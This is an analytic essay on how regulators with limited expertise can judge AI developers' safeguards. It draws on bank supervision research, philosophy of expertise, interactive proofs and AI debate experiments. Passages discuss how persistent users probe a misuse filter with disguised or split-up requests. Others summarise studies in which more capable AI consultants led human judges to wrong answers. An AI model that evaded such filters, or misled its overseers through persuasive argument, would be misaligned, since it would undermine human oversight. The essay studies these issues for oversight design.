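# Can supervisors with limited expertise assess AI risk controls they cannot replicate?

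## What supervisors are asked to judge, and what replication would mean

Governments are beginning to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This includes judging whether a company's safeguards do what the company claims. Officials will usually know less about the system than the engineers who built it, and much of their evidence will come from the company. Bank supervisors have had the same problem for decades, and most of what researchers know about how well this job can be done comes from banking.

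Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its misuse filter, a program that screens what users ask an AI model, blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The developer hands over a test report. Its staff sent 2,000 such requests and the filter stopped 1,980 of them. The arithmetic is fine, but to believe that the filter works the regulator would need to know quite a lot more:

- Who wrote the 2,000 requests, and who decided that they were dangerous. A blunt request in English is easier to catch than one in disguise, or one that a user spreads over several innocent-looking conversations.
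- Whether the developer tuned the filter on the same requests. If so, the 99% partly measures memory.
- Whether the developer ran other tests and left them out.
- How many harmless requests the filter blocks. A filter that refuses everything scores 100%, and no company would keep it switched on.
- Whether the tested version is the one now in service, and whether every route to the model passes through it.
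- What a user gains from the requests that get through. Twenty useless answers matter less than one good one.
- How many times the same person can try.

If each attempt to get past the filter had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because the filter may stop one sort of request every time and miss another sort every time, and a persistent user learns which sort gets through. The developer may also notice the attempts and ban the user, but the regulator would have to judge that second safeguard too.

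### The terms

The filter is a risk control, meaning a measure to keep a risk within bounds. Other examples are a monitoring system and a limit on what an AI agent may access. The test report is assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a risk control works. It is also firm-produced evidence, meaning anything that the supervised firm, or someone it selects and pays, has generated, chosen or summarised. This includes evidence from an outside laboratory that the developer hires and briefs.

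The best evidence often comes from the firm, whose staff know the system and hold the logs, but the firm's incentives may differ from the public's. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) describes this problem in banking with a simple model. A bank has assets *A* and debts *D*, earns a gross return *x* on its assets, and fails when *Ax* is less than *D*. Its owners then receive nothing, however large the shortfall. The authority cares about the whole shortfall, plus the damage that the failure does to everyone else. A control that only reduces the very worst losses is therefore worth a good deal to the public and nothing to the owners. An AI developer is in a similar position to the extent that misuse harms other people and nobody makes the developer pay for it.

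Regulation means writing general rules, while supervision is continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can demand private information and have discretion over how to respond. In Eisenbach and colleagues' distinction, a rule can depend only on facts a court could verify, such as a bank's balance sheet, whereas a supervisor can act on signals that would be hard to prove. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, applies the same combination of information and discretion to AI. A law might require every developer to have a misuse filter and test it. A supervisor would judge whether the tests show that the filter is good enough. In practice, an examiner does this, the official who inspects the firm and judges its condition or its controls. The expertise gap is the difference between what the firm's specialists and the supervisor's staff know about the system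 under review.

### How bank supervision works

US examiners inspect a bank on site every 12 months, or every 18 if it qualifies for the longer cycle, which a new rule opens to nearly 200 more banks, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. The largest groups are supervised continuously and typically have several examinations a year, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains. Examiners then give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six components whose initials spell CAMELS: capital adequacy (the owners' cushion against losses), asset quality (how sound the loans are), management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when asked) and sensitivity to market risk. The system dates from 1979, and sensitivity to market risk was added in 1996, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).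 On 4 December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which recommends common standards to the US agencies, finished a revision that keeps the basic structure but ties ratings more closely to risks that could materially affect a bank's finances, as FFIEC (2026) announced. The agencies still have to adopt it. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, will use the old version until it is adopted, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

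Supervisors record a significant weakness as a supervisory finding, which the bank has to correct. The common form is a matter requiring attention, or MRA, which also has a more urgent version. At the end of 2025 the eight largest and most complex US banking groups had 121 findings of these two kinds open with the Federal Reserve. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes how the bank then draws up a plan, and supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is slow, they can downgrade it, restrict its growth, dividends or takeovers, and move on to formal enforcement. Formal enforcement includes cease-and-desist orders, fines and, at the extreme, the end of the bank's deposit insurance, according to *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), by the OCC and the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. The Federal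 Reserve discloses formal enforcement actions, but MRAs generally stay between the bank and its supervisor.

### Five depths of checking

A regulator that wants to test the developer's 99% can go to any of five depths, at rising cost.

The easiest method is to read the firm's test report, design notes and log of changes to the filter. An examiner who has never built a filter can still notice that all 2,000 test requests are in English, or that the tests predate the current version. But the developer wrote all of these documents, and a developer that writes good documents can look good even if its filter is poor. This is called paper compliance, meaning that a firm meets the requirements for documents and procedures without reducing the risk they were supposed to reduce.

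Examiners can also question the staff. They might ask the engineer who ran the tests which results were surprising, then ask that engineer and a colleague, separately, how they would try to get past the filter. A non-expert can notice when the two engineers' answers differ, but knowing what to ask takes some expertise, and the method works badly on people whose employer has rehearsed them.

Reperformance goes further because the examiner repeats a sample of the firm's own checks with the firm's tools and data. Suppose the developer had recorded 40 misses as blocks, so that the true miss rate was 3% rather than 1%. An examiner who reran 100 of the 2,000 requests, chosen at random, would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40. This takes an afternoon and is a strong check on honest record-keeping, but it doesn't test whether the developer chose the right 2,000 requests.

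For that, the supervisor has to design new tests and run them on the developer's filter. If an examiner sends 300 new requests of one kind and the filter blocks them all, a miss rate above 1% for that kind is hard to believe, because a filter that misses 1% would block all 300 only about one time in twenty. A failure is more informative, since a single answer to a really dangerous request shows that the filter fails on that request. These tests also require different knowledge, because the examiner needs to understand how people misuse models but can know fairly little about how the developer built the filter. An embedded assessment, in which outside assessors work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff, can combine new tests with reperformance and questioning.

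Finally, the supervisor can attempt replication, which means building an independent version of the filter, or of the whole test, and checking whether the result is again 99%. This requires engineers, computing power and a stock of dangerous examples, and few public bodies could do it for every control at every developer. Replication can expose undocumented choices that the developer made without noticing.

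Of the five options, only building an independent version fully replicates a control, so a supervisor that "cannot replicate" one still has the other four. Replication is also not always the most useful option. If two teams share a mistaken idea of what a dangerous request looks like, they will build filters with the same gap, and their scores will agree. Rebuilding a filter also doesn't show whether the developer's own filter is running. A supervisor worried about a determined user would probably learn more from running new tests on the filter in service than from rebuilding it.

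How deeply supervisors check depends on their resources as well as their ability, and bank supervisors have lately chosen to check less deeply. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told Federal Reserve examiners to stop running their own checks on whether a bank has fixed a problem if the bank's internal audit has already confirmed the fix. Examiners are to assess the auditors' work and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it. They may still check for themselves where the bank has no internal audit, where the auditors have not validated the fix, or where supervisors have judged internal audit ineffective. The stated aim of the wider changes is to keep attention on the most important risks. In practice, for this one task, the Federal Reserve has moved from something like reperformance to reviewing evidence the bank produces, so the reliability of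 its supervision now depends heavily on whether examiners can tell a good audit department from a bad one.

### Three ways an assessment fails

In Eisenbach and colleagues' model, the supervisor spends resources to monitor the bank, receives an informative but noisy signal, and then decides whether to spend more on an intervention. An assessment of the misuse filter can fail at the same steps, and extra expertise helps more at some steps than at others.

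The supervisor may not see the problem. For example, a filter might let through requests in a rarely used language that the developer never tested and no examiner thought to try. More thorough checking is the obvious remedy.

A supervisor may also see a problem but be unable to judge its importance. Suppose an examiner finds that 5% of disguised requests get an answer. Whether that is an emergency depends on how much the answers would help someone make a weapon, which a biologist might be able to judge but the examiner cannot. The expertise gap probably does the most harm here, and recent changes in US bank supervision have made this kind of judgment more important. Under the Guynn and Williams memo, a Federal Reserve finding on safety grounds requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or significant harm that has already happened, and staff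 need evidence that their estimate is plausible. The OCC and the FDIC have a comparable rule, in effect since 2 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Their examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for an imprudent practice only if it has materially harmed the bank, if they could reasonably expect it to do so, or if it threatens the deposit insurance fund. They can issue an MRA for a breach of banking law without showing any of these. Formal enforcement against an unsafe practice that has not yet done harm requires that harm be likely, not merely possible, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Weaknesses that do not meet the threshold for an MRA become "supervisory observations", which the bank is free to ignore.

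Opponents of the rule told the two agencies that it would keep examiners from raising risks early, and some argued that sloppy procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these critics had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisory experience. Even if the agencies are right about banks, the standard would not suit a misuse filter well. Bank examiners can use a long history of losses to estimate probabilities. Wills describes many AI risks, especially the most serious, as still speculative. An AI examiner who had to show that harm was probable might therefore see a real hole in the filter but be unable to make a finding about it.

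The remaining failure is to judge the problem correctly and not act. An examiner might report that the filter is weak, and a superior might decide not to pursue it because the developer is about to launch a product or because the agency fears a lawsuit. Hirtle and colleagues mention a similar problem in banking, where a bank has influence over its supervisors and they treat it leniently. Hiring better engineers would do little to fix this. Some restraint is reasonable, though, because intervention is costly and suspicions are sometimes wrong. A supervisor who acted on all of them would also do harm.

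These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside. Eisenbach and colleagues show that a bank's default alone is not enough to tell whether the bank misbehaved, the supervisor made a mistake, or a risky business had bad luck. Similarly, a year without a disaster does not establish that the filter worked, because it is also what would happen if nobody had seriously tried to get past it.

### Why most of the evidence comes from banks

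Learning which failure occurred requires records of what supervisors looked at, concluded and did. Banking has such records, and when the agencies reviewed CAMELS for the 2026 revision, they could analyse ratings from 2000 to 2025. The Federal Register notice also cites research in which supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance sheet figures alone. If that is right, examiners learn something from inside a bank that its published accounts do not show.

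Researchers have had access to some of these confidential records. Hirtle and colleagues used Federal Reserve data on the hours examiners spend at each bank, as did Eisenbach and colleagues. Most of these researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which helps to explain their access and is also a reason to read their conclusions about supervision with some care.

Banks also model their own risk, as AI developers do and many other supervised firms do not. Until the early 1990s, examiners typically reviewed the quality of a bank's loans and other assets once a year, as of a given date. Since then, Hirtle and colleagues write, supervisors have turned towards how the bank manages and models its risks, and this is now the subject of much of their contact with large banks. The clearest example is the internal model, a bank's own statistical model of its risk, which it may use to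 set its required capital once a supervisor approves it. The bank's specialists build the model, the bank supplies much of the evidence that it works, and an official who knows less about it must decide whether to approve it. The official can use backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened.

Even in banking, the most important outcome, the failure of a large bank, is rare, so Hirtle and colleagues instead had to measure supervision's effect on things like bad loans and swings in earnings.

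## Theory and experiments on judging someone who knows more

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which one to believe, without the time or ability to become an expert first. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth trusting, and so cannot judge the experts' answers directly. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic, because someone who doesn't share an expert's reasons may still have good grounds for thinking that the expert has some.

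Goldman lists five sources of such grounds:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people who know the field, including degrees and other credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman's novice hears from two experts who disagree, whereas a regulator usually hears from one developer, whose staff give the same account, at least in public. The developer also wants approval. *Living with Ignorance* calls this a "strategic expertise context", in which one side knows more, both sides know it, and their interests differ enough to justify some distrust.

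### One developer and no rival

Most of what an expert says in an argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But if one expert replies to every objection and the other never does, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more. A smooth manner is much weaker evidence, since a lawyer can coach a witness to have one. When the developer is the only expert present, nobody raises objections unless the examiner does, so the evidence from replies is mostly unavailable. A regulator can recover it by paying people who have broken other companies' filters to argue with the developer's engineers.

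Agreement is easier to come by and often worth less. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H and expert Y agrees. The strength of the two opinions together depends on this ratio:

P(X believes H | H true) × P(Y agrees with X | H true) ÷ [P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y agrees with X | H false)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the two Y terms cancel, and Y's opinion adds nothing. This holds whether Y always agrees with X or does so only 40% of the time. A laboratory that only reruns the developer's own 2,000 test requests comes close to this case, since it would get 99% again whether or not the developer chose sensible requests. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The cancellation is simple algebra,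 though, and a regulator can ask whether the laboratory could have disagreed and whether anyone would have heard about it.

Credentials survive better, but they are evidence about people. A superb engineer may have had two weeks to test the filter.

The regulator knows in advance that the developer has an interest in a favourable assessment. This is a reason to discount the developer's claims, but it doesn't establish by how much. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded studies. Companies may have funded studies of better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Even so, these figures make a favourable company-funded study weak evidence and an unfavourable one strong evidence. Similarly, a developer's report that its own filter failed deserves more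 belief than a report that it succeeded.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. For a misuse filter, the most important prediction is that nobody will get serious help with a weapon, and no regulator wants to see that tested. Smaller predictions can still build up a record. Before an outside team attacks the filter, the regulator could ask the developer to write down what share of disguised requests will get through. If the developer writes 1% and the result is 8%, the developer does not understand its own filter. Bank supervisors do something similar with statistical backtests. However, accuracy about common events may not carry over to rare ones.

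*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, however, that assessing experts in this indirect way will not reliably give a novice a better justified opinion. That seems a fair worry about jurors and newspaper readers, who have to rely on the evidence they are given. A regulator can commission a rival expert, demand a forecast or order a new test, so it has less excuse for remaining in the novice's position.

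### How much a good report is worth

Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that a filter works, and the developer then sends a report on tests it chose itself. Because of that choice, the report looks good 60% of the time even if the filter doesn't work, and it always looks good if the filter does. Out of 100 such filters, 80 work and have good reports, and 12 of the 20 that don't work also have good reports. The filter therefore works in 80 of the 92 cases with a good report, so a good report raises the regulator's confidence from 80% to 87%.

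Now an examiner runs an independent spot check, which a working filter passes 95% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. On average, 76 of the 80 working filters pass, as do 3.6 of the 12 bad ones with good reports, so confidence in a filter that passes rises from 87% to about 95% (76 out of 79.6). The other 4 working filters and 8.4 bad ones fail, so confidence in a filter that fails drops from 87% to 32%, a much larger change.

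The value of a pass as evidence depends on how often a bad control would also pass. If bad filters passed the spot check 90% of the time, a pass would raise confidence from 87% to only 88%, however long the examiner spent on it. If they passed 5% of the time, confidence would rise to 99%. Expertise helps an examiner choose checks that bad filters rarely pass, and judge whether a given check is one of them. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but estimating how often bad filters pass requires some idea of how filters go wrong.

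The example also relies on Goldman's point about independence, because it assumes that a bad filter with a good report is no more likely than other bad filters to pass the spot check. That assumption is false if the examiner's attacks come from the same public list that the developer used to tune the filter, and the right answer is then closer to 87% than to 95%.

### Fluency without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a craft fluently without practising it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, so on their view someone who could not build a filter could still know how filters go wrong. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) regard interactional expertise as a main resource of people who manage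 technical projects, and they think peer review would be impossible without it. They also make a bolder conjecture, which they admit may be wrong, that someone with enough such exposure could do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

The best example comes from Collins's own fieldwork. He spent years among the physicists building LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space). In 2000 he argued with its director, Barry Barish, about whether the full-sized instruments, 4 kilometres long, might run into unexpected noise. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise almost low enough and that the extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the same configuration, with a technique called power recycling. It had not, and Barish agreed that "of course" some noise could depend on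 the configuration, though he thought such noise would take hard work to fix and was not a fundamental obstacle. Collins could not do the physicists' calculations, but he had noticed that the machine they had tested differed from the one they were going to build. An examiner who asks whether the developer tested the version of the filter now in service is making much the same check.

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with imitation games, in which a judge sends the same questions to a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell them apart by their written answers. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that, in experiments on groups such as the colour-blind, people well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable from its full members, whereas poorly socialised people were not. Collins then played the game himself,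 answering seven technical questions set by a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other physicists compared his answers with a real specialist's. Seven of them could not tell which was which, and two thought that Collins was the physicist. However, the rules excluded mathematical questions, and the answers were edited to remove obvious differences of style.

A later, more elaborate game is more useful for thinking about regulators. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how nine people answered eight new questions and several sets of markers scored the answers out of 32.

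| Who answered | Marks from specialists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists did barely better than the social scientists, even though they worked alongside the specialists and went to their seminars. By analogy, an AI regulator shouldn't assume that a doctorate in machine learning equips someone to judge misuse filters. When marking the answers, the social scientists with no background rated everyone as about equally expert. Those who knew Collins's work ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the specialists did, although people like them had answered the questions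 badly. This hints that recognising a good answer takes less knowledge than giving one, but only two social scientists of each kind did the marking.

Interactional expertise is slow to acquire and easy to lose. Collins took nearly a decade of deep immersion to reach the standard of the first game, and Collins and Evans warn against a "lite" version of the idea, in which people claim the expertise without showing that they have it. By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year. He was sure the physicists were wrong about why one might build a detector underground, until he found out that the field's view had changed some years earlier. A few phone calls could fix gaps like that, but he found it harder to replace his knowledge of whom to believe. When 45 people sent emails about a possible detection, he knew roughly 20 of them, where a few years before he might have known 40.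 An examiner who left AI for another job for a few years would have the same problem, and AI engineering probably changes faster than the physics Collins followed.

Collins also writes of the physicists that "I got to like them and like their project." That was harmless for a sociologist, but an examiner who spent as many years sharing lunches and conferences with the people they supervise might learn enough to spot a weak control and also become reluctant to point it out.

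### When checking is easier than producing

A person needs almost no expertise to check some claims, such as theorems with machine-checked proofs. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from the ones before. Finding the proof may take years, but the person running the program can check it without rediscovering or understanding it. Unless the program has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof. A person still has to read the theorem because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the formal statement may not match the intended claim.

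Zhang and colleagues study when a person with limited time can safely accept a claim from a language model that knows more. Random checks can be enough, and one of their examples is an old test for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids of numbers, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claim that the answer is a grid C, a person can pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, work out A × (B × r), and compare it with C × r. This takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes ten such tests less than once in 1,000 attempts.

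Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if each check has a known limit on how often it passes a false claim, and the person checking has a known limit on mistakes, then the chance of ever accepting a false claim can be kept below any chosen level, whatever the other side does. But each extra check is another chance for a true claim to fail. An examiner who made a mistake on 2% of checks and rejected a control after a single failure would reject a sound control about a third of the time over 20 checks.

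No such certificate exists for the claim that a filter will hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The matrix test works because even a single error in C is guaranteed to show up for at least half of all random lists. A flawed filter has no guaranteed minimum failure rate, not even one request in a million. It may fail only on requests with some peculiar form, which an attacker will search for and a random sample will miss. The regulator therefore has no known limit on how often a bad filter would pass, and the proof requires one. There is also no formal definition of a dangerous request that a program could use.

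Narrower claims are easier to assess. An examiner can put an upper limit on a filter's miss rate for one kind of request, as in the earlier example with 300 requests. Some other risk controls are easier to analyze mathematically than a filter. For example, it may be possible to prove from the code whether a piece of software gives an AI agent any route to a particular database, at least for the routes that the formal description of the system includes.

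### Experiments with non-expert judges

When a claim has no certificate, the supervisor has to rely on arguments about it. AI researchers have tested how well non-experts do this, because they expect people to have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a consultancy, one expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and a judge who knows less asks questions and then decides. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. A regulator who hears only from the developer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and hiring a challenger to argue against the developer turns the process into a debate.

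Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, as experts and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the experts could read, but the experts could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified. Two newer studies used AI models as the experts and asked human judges about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often human judges answered correctly.

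| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.25% before, 48.75% after |

In the two newer experiments, questioning a single expert of doubtful honesty did not improve people's judgments. Judges in the 2023 experiment did learn something from a consultant, since they usually began at about 50%. The verified quotations may explain the difference, because they gave the judge evidence that the consultant could select but not make up.

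Selection was still a serious problem. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. If a regulator starts out 80% confident in a filter and the developer's engineers then convince them that it works, these figures imply that their confidence should rise to about 90%. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found that consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, so a lack of material does not explain these failures.

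Judges can become less accurate when the expert advising them is more capable. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies and had a better sense of when they were right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, summarise another result from that work: judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate.

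The case for bringing in a challenger is good but not overwhelming. With GPT-4 playing the experts, Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Regulators shouldn't count on newer models or companies having the same weakness. Debate also seems to help most when the expert has information that the judge could understand if shown it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacks skill rather than information. A challenger could therefore probably help an examiner find a missing test result, but might do less to help the examiner judge a subtle flaw in the filter's design. In the newest experiment, the score after debate was 57.6%, not far above the 50%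 expected from guessing.

Groups of judges did better. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk among themselves after a debate added nothing. Weaker AI models were unreliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. An understaffed regulator therefore can't assume that a cheap model will judge reliably on its behalf.

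In all of these designs, the expert argues for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas most developers are presumably right about most of their controls. Recchia and colleagues came closer to the developers' situation by telling people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 participants answered questions that the model got right 75% of the time. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. An examiner who prepares by reading up on the subject may have the same problem.

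Unlike these volunteers, professional examiners can spend weeks on a question, demand documents and come back the following year. But the volunteers only had to choose between two answers, one of which was right, whereas examiners have no such short list of the ways a filter might fail.

### What makes a firm comply

A developer decides how good to make its filter partly by thinking about what an inspection would find. In the simplest model, the firm saves *c* by skimping on the control. The supervisor inspects with probability *p*, an inspection detects the skimping with probability *d*, and detection costs the firm a penalty *F*. The firm complies if

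*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *c*

If skimping saves 10, the penalty is 100 and the supervisor inspects half the time, *d* has to be at least 0.2. An examiner who would miss four out of five bad filters is therefore just good enough to deter skimping, which is encouraging for supervisors with limited expertise.

More intensive supervision raises *p* and expertise raises *d*, but each can substitute for the other only up to a point. If *d* is 0.1, the supervisor has to inspect every time. If *d* is 0.05, the expected penalty is only 5 even with constant inspection, so the firm skimps. If *d* is zero, more inspection achieves nothing. Studies of banks mostly find that closer supervision reduces risk-taking, which suggests that bank examiners' *d* is appreciably above zero, but an AI regulator can't assume that its own is.

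The formula does not account for supervisors who detect a problem but fail to act. If that happens half the time, the *d* required in the example doubles to 0.4. The formula also sets no limit on the penalty, which cannot exceed what the firm has to lose. If an inspection can also wrongly penalise a careful firm, with probability *f*, the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *c*. A supervisor who fails 30% of good filters as well as 30% of bad ones therefore gives firms no incentive to build good ones.

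The formula also takes for granted that the supervisor can prove what it has found. Repullo (2025), in *Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking*, models a supervisor who acts on information that no third party could verify. A bank chooses how risky to be. The supervisor then receives a noisy signal of how the bank's investments will turn out, and may close the bank early, in which case the owners get nothing. (In the model by Eisenbach and colleagues, the signal is about the bank's conduct instead of its results.)

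The supervisor closes the bank if, given the signal, the expected return is less than what the bank owes its depositors. Repullo shows that the supervisor should close the bank when the signal is below 1 − *τ*(*R* − 1), where the debt is set to 1, *R* is the average return, and *τ* is the noise as a multiple of the natural variation in returns. With an average return of 1.2 and no noise, the cut-off is 1. With *τ* = 1, it drops to 0.8, because a supervisor with poor information should require worse news before taking such a drastic step.

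Supervision of this kind makes the bank choose less risk, unless the supervisor's information is perfect or useless. A perfectly informed supervisor would close exactly the banks that were going to fail, whose owners would have got nothing anyway. A supervisor with useless information never closes any bank. In both cases, supervision gives the owners no reason to take less risk. A supervisor with useful but imperfect information sometimes closes a bank that would have survived. The owners lose from that, so they take less risk to avoid it. A supervisor who is quicker to close banks reduces risk further.

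In the model, more noise always makes society worse off, even where it makes banks more careful, partly because the supervisor shuts sound banks by mistake. The model therefore gives regulators no reason to want to know less. The result about perfect information depends on closure being the only sanction. If the supervisor could observe the bank's choice of risk and fine the bank for it, better information would deter more, as in the simple formula. The supervisor's mistakes make banks more careful only because riskier banks are more exposed to them. Repullo partly builds this in by assuming that the noise grows with the bank's risk. If an AI supervisor's mistakes fell equally on careful and careless developers, they would do harm without giving anyone a reason to take more care.

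## Studies of how much supervision banks receive

If the deterrence argument is right, a bank should take less risk when its supervisor is more likely to examine it. This is hard to check on real banks because supervisors give the most attention to those already in trouble. In the Federal Reserve records that Hirtle and colleagues analysed, the banks that received the most hours of supervision also had more bad loans and more volatile earnings, a pattern that could make supervision look harmful even if it reduces risk. Researchers therefore look for cases in which a bank got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to its condition, and the best they have found is an office move that went badly.

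### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent most of the money out as home mortgages. The ninth district's bank, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, was in Little Rock. Texans had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, and it moved there in September 1983, only a few months after the move was approved. The official reason was that Dallas had better transport links. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including the chief. Nearly all of the other 11 were clerical staff or junior assistants. Only two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, one supervisor normally handled at most three thrifts.

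Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the resignations as a natural experiment. A 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, gives the details. The rules did not change, and federally chartered thrifts in every district had the same capital requirements and the same limits on what they could own, so the ninth district differed only in how closely its thrifts were supervised. The shortage lasted because the White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983, and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and most of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days.

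Risk-taking was unusually easy to measure at the time because Congress had recently, in 1980 and 1982, let thrifts expand into businesses that few of their managers knew. These were commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could, for example, develop housing. Kandrac and Schlusche calculated the combined share of each thrift's assets in these three categories. In December 1982, the average share was 9.8% in the ninth district and 7.3% elsewhere, according to their slides.

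They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change in the other districts)

If the risky share had risen by 6 percentage points in the ninth district and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected all thrifts equally, such as national interest rates, as well as any lasting difference between the districts. It relies on the assumption that without the move the risky share would have changed by the same amount everywhere. The assumption looks reasonable, since the two lines ran in parallel before the move. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated these effects:

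| Measure | Change in the ninth district relative to other districts |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, as a share of assets | Up about 5 points on average, or 3.5 after adjusting for local conditions and the thrift's own finances; up more than 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Up 15% to 21% |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Core capital, as a share of assets | Down about 1 point |

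Thrifts had very little room for losses. By the mid-1980s their net worth averaged about 3.5% of assets under the regulators' definition, and less than 1% counting only tangible net worth. If an average thrift put another 7% of its assets into risky loans and lost 15% of that amount, it would lose about 1% of its assets, enough to wipe out its tangible net worth.

The capital figures are an example of paper compliance. The thrifts that nobody was visiting reported more capital than their peers while their real cushion shrank, because the rules let them count items such as goodwill and deferred losses on assets they had already sold. An official who saw only the headline ratio would have thought the ninth district was getting safer. But the thrifts' filings, from which Kandrac and Schlusche built their measure, also showed the risky loans. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington therefore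 kept receiving evidence of trouble for two years, but nobody used it to restrain the thrifts.

At the start of 1986, the board's chairman borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for an intensive six-week campaign. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 number, and many thrifts had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived.

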